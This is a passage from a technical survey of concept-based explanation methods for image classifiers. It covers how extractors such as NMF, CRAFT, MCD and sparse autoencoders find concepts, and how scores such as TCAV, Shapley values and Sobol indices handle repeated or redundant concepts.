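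Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular concept vectors, which rules out "beak" and "plumage" as a pair. When applied without first subtracting the average, it gives (0.24, 0.53, 0.81) and (0.88, 0.23, −0.42), which also reproduce $A$ exactly, apart from rounding. But the first responds to every patch, and the second is positive for beaks and negative for plumage, so neither has an obvious name. PCA usually does subtract the average, so it captures variation and may miss a concept that is present in every picture, such as the head in pictures of dogs.

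### Non-negative parts

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) applied NMF to the last feature maps of convolutional networks. Their method, ICE, treats the activations at each grid position as one row of $A$, so it doesn't have to cut up images or fill them with grey. They tried 5 to 50 concepts per class and used ten in a user study, where participants saw a highlighted region and chose the matching concept from five candidates. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, participants chose correctly 74.4% of the time with NMF, 66.3% with K-means and 37.8% with PCA. The difference between NMF and K-means could be due to chance.

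When ICE is set to extract more concepts, NMF recalculates all the concept vectors, so a "beak" from a list of ten may have no exact counterpart in a list of fifteen. PCA keeps its existing vectors and adds new ones.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. The factorisation uses no information about position, so any such split must come from the activations. CRAFT collects pictures that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, and takes rectangular crops. It then averages each crop's activations over positions and applies NMF to the averages. For a new picture, it keeps $V$ fixed and computes only the amounts in $U$. In a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 had labelled "shovel", the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers.

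CRAFT also has a recursive step. Near a classifier's output, the activations for images of the same class become more alike, which can merge several concepts into one. When a concept makes no sense to the user, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and runs NMF again on their activations in an earlier layer. This may split one concept into, say, three sub-concepts, so the number of concepts in the final list also depends on how often the user repeats the step.

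### Subspaces instead of directions

A basketball shirt can be red, blue or white, and the network's activations for it may differ accordingly. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore defines a concept as a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of a few vectors. MCD approximates each position's activation vector as a combination of as few others as possible. It then groups the vectors that can be rebuilt from one another and applies PCA within each group to find the vectors that span the concept.

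The user sets a completeness target instead of a number of concepts. Completeness is the share of the squared length of the class's weight vector $w$ that the concepts' subspaces together cover. With a target of 0.5, MCD explained a police van with five concepts plus a remainder. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest the names "windows/livery", "livery", "blue lights", "building" and "tires" for the concepts. Livery appears in two of these, even though they designed MCD to avoid splitting concepts into many small pieces.

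MCD's subspaces don't have to be perpendicular, because ordinary training doesn't force a network's concepts to be. Vielhaben and colleagues compared MCD with two methods that do require perpendicularity, and those two methods consistently found only one relevant concept. Some other extractors, such as MACE and *PACE* (Kamakshi, Gupta and Krishnan, 2021), use a penalty to discourage similar concepts. Such constraints and penalties shorten the list of concepts, but they can also hide real similarities between concepts in the network.

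*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) combines MCD's subspaces with clearer image regions. Its method, HU-MCD, cuts out the regions with Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects. HU-MCD passes each outline through the network along with the picture, so that activations from outside the region can be excluded in later layers without filling the surroundings with grey. The number of clusters equals the average number of segments per picture, and only clusters with more than 50 segments count as concepts, according to the paper's supplement.

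In a study, 41 participants matched a region to its concept 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD, where chance was 20%. They recognised about half of MCD's concepts individually but could not tell them apart, because the concepts for one class looked so similar. The similarity may arise partly because Grobrügge and colleagues made MCD produce at least five concepts for every class. HU-MCD gets its regions from Segment Anything, which was trained on outlines that people had approved or drawn, so the regions suit human viewers but need not match the divisions that the classifier makes.

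### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of concepts, only a few of which may be active at once. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. For an activation vector $x$, it computes the amount $u$ of each concept and then the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

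$$u = \max(0,\, Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Vu + c$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the amounts:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i u_i$$

The user chooses $\lambda$, and a larger value makes fewer concepts active. The Top-K version has no penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest amounts. The user also chooses the number of concepts, which usually exceeds the number of units in the layer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested autoencoders on the 768 outputs of DINOv3, a vision model trained without class labels.

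Wider autoencoders often show *feature splitting*, in which several narrow concepts replace a broad one. "Dog" might become one concept for each breed. Another failure is *feature absorption*, in which a narrow concept takes over some of a broad one's cases, so that "dog" stays inactive for poodles.

A single concept may also require several autoencoder neurons. In a standard autoencoder, each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If pictures of other things surround the pictures of tigers in that space, one boundary can't separate the tigers from the rest, but several neurons together can. All of these neurons are active for tigers and might receive the same label, although each excludes different pictures.

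### Different lists from one network

The extractors differ most in how they arrive at the number of concepts and in the constraint they impose.

| Extractor | What determines the number of concepts | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | The label set and the thresholds | One unit at a time |
| Concept vectors | The user's questions | A flat boundary |
| ACE | 25 clusters, then filtering | One concept per segment |
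| ICE | The user's choice, 5 to 50 in tests | No negative numbers |
| CRAFT | The user's choice, then recursion | No negative numbers |
| MCD | A completeness target | Linear subspaces |
| HU-MCD | Average segments per picture | Linear subspaces |
| Sparse autoencoder | The user's choice of width | Few active concepts |

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, compared their subspace method, which preceded MCD, with PCA on the same layer of VGG16, using five concepts for each. For the class "basketball", the subspace method found shirts, heads, the ball and the gym's floor and walls. PCA found blurrier concepts, none of which was the ball. PCA also needed separate vectors for shirts of different colours, which the subspace method treated as one concept.

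The choice of layer can also matter. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses ten clusters in a middle layer by default, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues, who invented ACE, used 25 clusters in a late layer. They say earlier layers are better at grouping textures and colours and later layers at grouping objects. The same class may therefore yield quite different concepts under the two settings.

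The list of concepts can also change when the user picks different pictures of the same class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of ImageNet pictures and measured how much the resulting vectors differed. For ResNet-50, the difference was 0.08 with K-means, 0.14 with NMF and 0.38 with PCA. PCA reconstructed the activations best and K-means worst, so a method can reconstruct activations closely and still produce an unstable list.

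### Conditions for a unique answer

The equation $A \approx UV$ doesn't have a unique solution by itself. Replacing $U$ with $UR$ and $V$ with $R^{-1}V$, for any invertible matrix $R$, leaves the product the same but changes the concepts. Non-negativity reduces this freedom but doesn't always remove it. For instance, removing the close-up of the beak from the example above allows a second exact factorisation, in which "beak with plumage", (2, 2, 2), replaces "beak".

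Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask when an extractor is certain to find the right concepts. They suppose that $K$ true components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generate each picture. The vector $z$ contains their values, and the network turns the picture into an activation vector $e = Dz$, where $D$ is an invertible matrix. An extractor produces a matrix $M$ with one concept direction per row. It *identifies* the components if, for every picture,

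$$Me = PSz$$

where $P$ only changes the order of the components and $S$ only their scale. Each extracted concept then measures exactly one true component.

PCA meets this definition if the components are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions in activation space. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for statistically independent directions, works for directions at any angle to each other. It requires the components to be independent, and at most one may follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Real concepts often violate these conditions. For example, the colours of a bird's wings and head tend to be correlated. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background, and Leemann and colleagues show a ResNet-50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern.

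They therefore propose two criteria that allow correlated components:

- *Disjoint mechanisms* requires that small changes in different components affect separate sets of pixels, as when one component controls the wings and another the head.
- *Independent mechanisms* lets the pixels overlap but requires that the changes be perpendicular to each other. The relative strengths of the components' effects must also vary between pictures. Otherwise an extractor could divide the sky into left and right or into upper and lower halves, with no way to choose between them.

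Both criteria also assume that the network ignores any change in the picture that doesn't come from the components.

Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on a small classifier for computer-generated pictures of geometric shapes, whose true components they knew. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, ICA scored 0.65 when the components were uncorrelated. When the floor and background colours were correlated, ICA scored between 0.31 and 0.41, and the disjoint-mechanisms method did somewhat better, at 0.39 to 0.44. For a ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs, one extracted concept neatly ordered the birds from black to white, but recovery could not be scored because nobody knows the true components of such photographs.

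The theorems also concern the components that generated the pictures, whereas MCD is meant to recover whatever concepts the network has learned. The two can differ, for example when a network never separates beak length from head size. When all the conditions hold, no concept can be repeated, because $M$ has exactly one row for each component. But ACE, ICE, CRAFT and MCD don't check these conditions, and their users don't know the true number of components. If one of these methods lists "plumage" twice, the network may have two distinct plumage features, or the user may have asked for too many concepts.

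## How importance is attributed to a concept

An *importance score* measures how much a concept contributes to a class score. Researchers calculate it in several ways, and the results can differ widely when concepts repeat. If an extractor lists "plumage" twice for a bird photograph, some formulas divide the credit between the two copies, some give each copy full credit, and some give neither copy any.

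### Slopes and their signs

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, concept vectors come with their own importance score. Let $a$ be a layer's activations for one picture, $S_c(a)$ the class score that the rest of the network computes from them, and $v$ a concept vector of length 1. The *directional derivative* is the rate at which the class score rises when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction:

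$$D_v(a) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{S_c(a + \varepsilon v) - S_c(a)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla S_c(a) \cdot v$$

The *TCAV score* (from "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of a class's pictures for which this rate is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{pictures of the class with } D_v(a) > 0}{\text{all pictures of the class}}$$

A score of 0.9 for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra" means that shifting the activations slightly toward "striped" would raise the zebra score in 90% of zebra pictures. The concept's score doesn't measure the size of the increase. A concept that raises the class score very slightly in every picture gets 1, while one that raises it strongly in 60% of pictures gets 0.6.

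Even a random set of pictures produces a vector with a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore train each concept vector about 500 times against different random pictures, and accept the concept only if a statistical test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. In two widely used networks, the accepted concepts included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

In the layer just before the class scores, $S_c$ is a weighted sum of the activations, so the slope is the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The slope varies in earlier layers, but Fel, Picard and colleagues object that gradients become noisier the farther a layer is from the output.

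TCAV scores each concept separately. If a list contains five nearly parallel vectors for stripes, all five get nearly the same score, and a reader who adds up the scores counts the stripes five times. For closely related concepts such as brown and black hair, Kim and colleagues suggest training a classifier to separate the two. The resulting vector captures only the difference between them.

### Removing a concept or adding it

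A more direct approach is to change the amount of a concept and recompute the class score. Let $u = (u_1, \dots, u_m)$ be the amounts of $m$ concepts in a picture, and $\gamma(u)$ the class score that the network computes from activations rebuilt from these amounts. Kůr and colleagues compare three rules for concept $i$:

$$\text{Deletion}_i = \gamma(u) - \gamma(u \text{ without } u_i)$$

$$\text{Insertion}_i = \gamma(u_i \text{ alone}) - \gamma(0)$$

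$$\text{Gradient-times-input}_i = u_i \, \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial u_i}$$

Deletion measures how much the class score drops when one concept is removed and all others stay. Insertion measures how much the concept adds to the score on its own. Gradient-times-input takes the slope of the class score with respect to the concept, evaluated at the current concept amounts, and multiplies it by the amount of that concept.

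Kůr and colleagues prove that the three rules agree whenever $\gamma$ is a weighted sum plus a constant, as it is for an extractor such as NMF in the layer before the class scores. In the earlier example, the concept vectors were (2, 1, 0) for "beak" and (0, 1, 2) for "plumage". If the class weights of the three units are 1, 0 and 2, the weight of "beak" is 2 and that of "plumage" is 4. A patch that contains one of each has activations (2, 2, 2) and a class score of 6, to which the beak contributes 2 and the plumage 4 under all three rules. ICE calculates its scores this way, multiplying a concept's average amount over the grid by its class weight.

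For the same layer, Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that deletion, gradient-times-input and two other attribution methods all achieve the best possible result on three measures of faithfulness, so these measures give no reason to prefer one method over another. In earlier layers, the rest of the network is no longer a weighted sum, so the methods can disagree and the contributions may not add up to the class score. Kůr and colleagues derive an upper limit on this error, but the limit was two to three orders of magnitude too high to be informative in a test with a nonlinear decoder on ResNet-50.

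### Completeness and Shapley values

Deletion and insertion each compare only two combinations of concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, consider all combinations. They begin with *completeness*, which measures how much of a network's accuracy survives when it only receives the concepts:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

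To measure accuracy from the concepts alone, the method calculates how strongly each patch matches each concept vector and sets weak matches to zero. A small additional network turns these values back into activations, and the classifier's remaining layers make the prediction. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on 50 classes, guessing is right 2% of the time, and the concepts alone give 81%, then completeness is (0.81 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.90.

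Yeh and colleagues divide this completeness among the concepts with the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Their version is called ConceptSHAP:

$$s_i = \sum_{T \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m - |T| - 1)!}{m!} \left[\eta(T \cup \{i\}) - \eta(T)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the full set of $m$ concepts and $T$ is any subset without concept $i$. If the concepts are added one at a time, the formula gives the average rise in completeness when concept $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders. With 53 concepts there are about nine quadrillion subsets, so any practical calculation has to use a sample.

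The Shapley value is the only score that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the total completeness.
- Two concepts that make the same difference to every subset of the others get equal scores.
- A concept that never makes a difference gets zero.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two completeness measures are the same weighted sum of the separate scores.

An artificial example from Yeh and colleagues shows why combinations matter. Each concept is present or absent with equal probability, and the prediction depends on whether the number of present concepts is odd or even. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the prediction, so completeness is 0 for every incomplete set and 1 for the full set. Each of the $m$ concepts has a Shapley value of $1/m$. Insertion would give every concept a score of zero, and a slope might also miss their importance.

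Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a network that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. They extracted 70 concepts and then removed one of any two whose vectors had a dot product above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18 degrees). This left 53 concepts, even though their training objective already penalised similar vectors. They removed the duplicates before scoring the concepts, which matters because under the first two conditions duplicates must share credit. One of the remaining concepts was a grass texture that was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, presumably because photos of all three often show grass.

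ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to accuracy over a dataset, not how much it influences a single prediction. In a test with film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found one concept of harsh criticism ("worst", "awful") and one of milder negative wording. Adding typical phrases from the harsh concept to reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases from the milder one lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the milder concept helps more with weakly negative reviews, which are harder to classify.

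### Random dimming

CRAFT uses *Sobol indices*, which come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a result. Fel, Picard and colleagues multiply the amount of every concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and record how the class score $Y$ fluctuates. If $M_i$ is the random number for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ are those for all the others, the *total Sobol index* is

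$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The index for concept $i$ is the share of the class score's total variance that involves that concept, either alone or through interactions with others. Its numerator is the variance of the score when only concept $i$ varies and the other concepts are fixed at random levels, averaged over many choices of those levels. Because each interaction is counted for every concept in it, the indices can add up to more than 1. They also have no sign, so a concept that counts against the class can score as highly as one that counts for it.

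The Sobol method dims concepts in a wide range of combinations, whereas TCAV uses a slope, which describes only tiny changes. When Fel, Picard and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance from more than 100,000 images, the class score fell faster with the Sobol order than with the TCAV order. This supports the Sobol ranking as a whole but doesn't show whether a repeated concept gets a sensible score.

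### Contributions that add up by design

All the scores so far are estimates that somebody calculates after training. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built a classifier whose class scores are exact sums of concept contributions. They started from a B-cos network, in which each unit with weights $\hat{w}$ of length 1 responds to an input $x$ with

$$(\hat{w} \cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(\hat{w}, x)\rvert^{B-1}$$

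Each unit computes a weighted sum that shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions, and it adds no constant. For any given image, a series of layers of these units therefore has the same effect as a single set of weights, although these weights change from image to image.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then inserted a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts into the network, also without constants. The later layers receive only the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds, so the concepts are part of the computation. If $U_k(p)$ is the amount of concept $k$ at position $p$ and $\tilde{W}_k^c(p)$ is its weight for class $c$ in this picture, the class score is

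$$S_c = \sum_k \underbrace{\sum_p \tilde{W}_k^c(p)\, U_k(p)}_{\text{contribution of concept } k}$$

In one picture, for example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". All classes share the same concepts, so one can compare two class scores for the same picture. When the network misclassified basketball as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores. The autoencoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

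Removing concepts in order of their contributions lowered class scores and accuracy faster than removing them in order of Sobol indices or slopes. In an early layer, accuracy collapsed after a few removals. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. These concepts are important for the network as a whole but can't explain why it classified an image as a bus rather than a lorry.

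The contributions add up exactly, but a concept's contribution doesn't necessarily equal the change in the output when that concept is removed. The weights $\tilde{W}$ depend on all the concepts in the image, so removing one concept can change the contributions of the others.

### MACE from end to end

*MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) uses one additional network to extract concepts and score their importance. This network, the model agnostic concept extractor, is attached to a trained classifier between its last convolutional layer and the layer after it. In the main experiment, the classifier was a VGG16 network for ten animal classes from AwA2, with about 400 pictures per class. Kumar and colleagues set the number of concepts to ten for every class.

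MACE starts by calculating a *concept map* for each concept $j$ of each class $k$. The map is a weighted sum of the feature maps $x_d$ of all units, with negative values set to zero:

$$c_{jk} = \max\left(0, \sum_d \theta^M_{jkd}\, x_d\right)$$

A concept's map, enlarged to the size of the photograph, shows where the concept occurs, for instance at a fox's ears. A small network for each class then turns the maps into *embeddings*, lists of 32 numbers. An embedding should be the same wherever the ears appear in the picture.

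To achieve this, Kumar and colleagues use a *triplet loss*. It compares the embedding $e^a$ of a concept in one picture with the embedding $e^p$ of the same concept in another picture of the class, and with the embedding $e^n$ of a different concept:

$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert e^a - e^p \rVert^2 - \lVert e^a - e^n \rVert^2 + \alpha\right)$$

The loss is zero once the different concept is farther from $e^a$ than the same concept is, by at least the margin $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, intending to make the embeddings of different concepts perpendicular. However, for vectors of length 1, an angle of 60 degrees is already enough when $e^a$ and $e^p$ coincide, so the loss allows considerable similarity between different concepts. The loss also acts only on the embeddings, and no term penalises two concept maps for marking the same part of the animal.

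The importance score in MACE is the *relevance* $r_{jk}$, the product of a learned weight vector and the embedding. The ten relevances for a class add up to a number that a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a probability:

$$r_{jk} = \theta^{R\,\top}_{jk} e_{jk}, \qquad P_k = \sigma\left(\sum_{j=1}^{10} r_{jk}\right)$$

Training adjusts the weights so that $P_k$ matches the probability the original classifier gives to class $k$. Suppose a fox picture has relevances of 3 for the muzzle, 1 for the ears, −1 for the legs and 0 for the rest. The sum is 3 and the probability is 0.95. Without the ears, the sum would be 2 and the probability 0.88.

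The final part of MACE uses the embeddings to rebuild the output of the classifier's next layer, and two further losses keep this output and the resulting predictions close to the originals. These losses tie the embeddings to the classifier, but the relevances come from the separate sum above, so they describe how MACE reproduces a probability. The classifier may compute that probability differently.

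Some of the concepts made no sense, so Kumar and colleagues discarded a concept in any of four cases:

- More than five of the ten pictures with the highest relevance belonged to other classes.
- The relevance was positive for more than half of all test pictures.
- The map covered 95% of the picture on average.
- The relevance was positive for fewer than 5% of the pictures of the concept's own class.

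Kumar and colleagues then trained MACE further with the remaining concepts. None of the four rules compares one concept with another, so they would keep two concepts for the same ears. In the supplement, Kumar and colleagues mention "some repetitive pattern" in the pictures of the learned concepts and say they removed the repetitions from the figure, so readers can't tell from it how often concepts repeated or how relevance was divided among them. They also report that the background had very high relevance in most pictures.

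To test the explanations, Kumar and colleagues masked a concept's region in the photograph and measured the drop in the class's probability. Masking the ears barely changed the prediction, which they attribute to the classifier compensating with the other concepts. They therefore masked the regions of all concepts together, and the probability fell more than it did with the masks from rival heatmap methods. Part of the difference may be because ten concept maps together can cover more of the picture than one heatmap.

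Compensation is a plausible reason for the small effect of the ears, but it's also possible that the classifier hardly uses them, or that the probability hides a real change in the class score. If a class's score is ten points above that of its only rival, lowering it by two points reduces the class's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9997. Measuring the class score instead of the probability would rule out this last possibility.

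Kumar and colleagues also applied MACE to a VGG16 network for ten scene classes from Places365, again with ten concepts per class. The four rules left only two or three useful concepts per class, such as the aeroplane and the background for "airfield". Kumar and colleagues suggest that the classifier needed few concepts because the scenes were so different from one another. If so, ten concepts per class was too many, and the surplus reflects that choice more than the size of the network.

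### Identical wings and one beak

A small example shows what the scores do with copies. Suppose a network has $n$ identical wing detectors and one beak detector, and computes the class score for "albatross" as

$$S = 4 \max(w_1, \dots, w_n) + b$$

When every detector has the value 1 for a photograph, the class score is 5. Deleting one wing detector does not change the score, because the maximum over the wing detectors is still 1, while deleting the beak detector lowers it by 1. Deletion therefore gives each wing detector an importance of 0 and the beak detector an importance of 1. Insertion gives each wing detector an importance of 4, because adding one alone raises the score from 0 to 4.

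A detector's Shapley value, computed here with the class score instead of completeness, is the average amount it adds to the score when the detectors are added in random order. The first wing detector added raises the score by 4, and the later ones add nothing. Each of the $n$ wing detectors has a $1/n$ chance of being first, so its Shapley value is $4/n$. The beak detector always adds 1, so its Shapley value is 1.

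| Score | Each wing, n = 2 | Beak, n = 2 | Each wing, n = 5 | Beak, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Insertion | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

A wing detector's Shapley value is twice the beak's when there are two wing detectors, but only 0.8 times the beak's when there are five. The network computes the same class score from the same photograph in both cases, and the wings as a whole matter four times as much as the beak. A wing's Sobol index also falls relative to the beak's, but more slowly, and drops below it only when there are six wing detectors. The directional derivative for a single wing doesn't exist here, because a slight increase in one detector raises the score at a rate of 4, while a slight decrease has no effect. The value that a program returns depends on how it handles ties.

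Deletion can therefore make the most important part of the bird look irrelevant, and the Shapley value can rank it lower because the network detects it several times. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) gives a similar example with three features, whose Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Duplicating the best feature three times lowers its value to 0.15 and raises the other two to 0.18, so they rank as the most important.

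Conversely, a positive Shapley value is not evidence that a concept adds anything to the rest of the list. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain of three variables, each equal to the one before plus random noise, and an outcome that depends directly only on the third. Once the third is known, the first two add no information about the outcome. The Shapley values, in units of explained variance, are still about 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, because the first two help predict the outcome in orders where they are added before the third.

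Both results are correct calculations of the Shapley value, which averages over all subsets, most of which never occur in the network. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why a measure of importance should depend on all of them. The four conditions are reasonable for dividing a fixed payment among workers, but an explanation doesn't need to divide a fixed total. A reader may prefer to learn that any one of five detectors would have been enough.

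### The same outputs from different weights

Linear layers avoid the problem with the maximum but have another one. Suppose a class score includes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are identical for every picture. Then

$$2x_1 + 2x_2 = 4x_1 + 0x_2$$

If two concepts are copies of each other, a network that gives them weights of 2 and 2 produces the same output on every image as one that gives them weights of 4 and 0. When both inputs equal 1, deletion, insertion and gradient-times-input all attribute 2 and 2 to the concepts in the first network, and 4 and 0 in the second. Weights of 7 and −3 also produce the same outputs, but an explanation would then present the second copy as evidence against the class. Exact contributions, such as those FaCT provides, don't resolve this because they accurately reflect the weights, which differ between the networks.

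The weights a network ends up with depend partly on chance. Gradient descent adjusts two weights by the same amount as long as their inputs are identical, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A common penalty on the sum of squared weights would favour 2 and 2 over 4 and 0, because the sum is 8 rather than 16.

The individual relevances in MACE may be similarly underdetermined. The triplet loss makes a concept's embedding nearly constant across pictures of its class, so its relevance is nearly constant too. Training the relevances to match the classifier's probability then mainly fixes the sum of the ten, not their individual values. Pictures of other classes may constrain those values further, but without more evidence there is little reason to trust how MACE divides relevance among repeated concepts.

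*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes two versions of Shapley values that treat this case differently. Both fill in a value for each input that is absent from a subset. The marginal version takes this value from other pictures, regardless of the remaining inputs. It describes the formula inside the network, so it again gives 2 and 2 for one network and 4 and 0 for the other. The conditional version chooses a value that fits the remaining inputs. Since $x_1$ reveals $x_2$, each input gets 2 in both networks (if the inputs are 1 in this picture and 0 on average). Networks that behave the same therefore get the same explanation, but in one of them half the credit goes to an input with a weight of zero.

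The choice between these versions depends on the purpose. Editing a network requires knowing which weights it uses, but the conditional version is better for finding out what information in the picture supports the prediction. With either version, the result depends on how many copies of a concept are on the list. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the modeller must decide which features count as players and which are redundant. It also discusses a variant that assigns zero to a fully redundant feature if it is causally derived from another. Two wing detectors in the same layer don't derive from each other, so this variant gives no reason to favour either.

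### Scores for groups of concepts

In the linear example, the individual weights are arbitrary but always sum to 4, so deleting both copies together lowers the class score by 4 in every version of the network. Deleting all the wing detectors together also has the same effect whether there are two or five. An explanation could treat all copies of a concept as one group and report the group's importance. Kumar and colleagues in effect did this when they masked all concepts at once, though they treated the whole list as a single group.

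Most of the scores extend easily to groups. The Shapley value can treat all the wings as one player, which then gets 4, compared with 1 for the beak. *FACE* (2025), which presents another concept extractor, defines the Sobol index for subsets of concepts as well as single concepts. The index for the group of wings depends on whether the wing detectors share a random number. If each detector has its own, the index is 0.91 with two detectors and 0.79 with five, because the largest of five random numbers varies less than the largest of two. If they all share one, the index is 0.94 for any number of detectors.

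A group score alone doesn't show that the network has redundant detectors, so it helps to report the effects of individual deletions too. For the albatross, the entry might read "wings, five detectors; removing any one lowers the class score by 0, removing all five lowers it by 4". A large gap between the two numbers is direct evidence of compensation, which five separate scores don't provide. Another option is to name a set of concepts that is sufficient for the prediction.

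Researchers still have to decide which concepts to group together. Yeh and colleagues' dot-product limit of 0.95 finds vectors that point in almost the same direction, but it would miss two detectors that have different vectors and respond to the same wings. Grouping by name or appearance could instead combine concepts that the network uses differently. Large groups also tend to look important merely because they contain more concepts, so a fair comparison would include random groups of the same size.

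## What makes two concepts redundant

Researchers call two concepts redundant for at least five reasons: both have the same label, both mark the same region of the image, their vectors are nearly parallel, one predicts the other, or the network still works with either one removed but not with both removed. A pair can meet one of these criteria and fail the rest. Only the last criterion is tested by removing concepts, so it gives the most direct evidence that a repeated concept is also redundant.

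### The same label

The simplest test counts units $i$ and $j$ as redundant if $L(i) = L(j)$, where $L$ is the label that a method such as Network Dissection assigns. The outcome depends heavily on which labels are available. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to describe a unit with a formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search starts from single labels. At each step it adds another label with AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten formulas that best match the unit's activations by IoU.

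Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, with 1,105 labels to choose from.

| Maximum labels per formula | Average units per description | Descriptions that occur only once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |

When the labels were single words, 15 units were labelled "pool table" and 12 "house". If all 512 units received a label, they had only about 196 different labels between them, and about 430 units shared a label with another unit. Almost all of this repetition disappeared with formulas of length three, although the network was the same. Some of the single words had also been poor descriptions. One unit labelled "bullring" responded to most kinds of sports field, and the longer formula raised its IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

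The 97% doesn't prove that the units do different things. With 1,105 labels, there are more than 220 million formulas of the form "A or B or C", so even slight differences between two units can lead to different formulas. For example, two units in the layer had the formulas "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop", and both sound like bathroom detectors. Exact copies would receive the same formula, though, so the result does suggest that the layer contains few of them.

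Freiesleben notes that Network Dissection linked up to 37 units of a ResNet to the single label "airplane". Because removing one unit usually has a small effect, he infers that removing all 37 would probably reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes only slightly. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) gives some reason to doubt this, since removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. The 37 airplane units may not be the most informative ones for any class, so testing his inference would require removing them together.

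### The same image region

A second test ignores names and compares places. Zhu and colleagues show a ProtoPNet explanation in which three of the four most active prototypes mark overlapping areas near a bird's wing. To measure such overlap, they introduced the *Distinctiveness Score*. For a picture $x$, they draw a box $R_k(x)$ of fixed size around the strongest match of each of the $K$ prototypes that belong to the picture's true class. They then average the IoU over all pairs of boxes:

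$$O(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k<l} \text{IoU}\big(R_k(x), R_l(x)\big)$$

The Distinctiveness Score is 1 minus the average of $O(x)$ over the test pictures. If two of three boxes coincide and the third lies elsewhere, $O(x)$ is 1/3 and the picture's score is 0.67. If two of five boxes coincide and the others are separate, the score is 0.9. Both explanations contain one repeated region but their scores differ, so scores are comparable only between networks with the same number of prototypes per class.

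ProtoPNet scored 12%, TesNet 82%, ProtoPool 90% and Zhu and colleagues' own method 94% when each used five prototypes per bird species and DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision transformer. So ProtoPNet's boxes overlapped almost completely. But in two example pictures, the areas its prototypes matched most strongly lay mostly in the background, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a network has several prototypes for one body part. Prototypes can also score high by matching different patches of background, which don't overlap. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the bird the prototypes cover.

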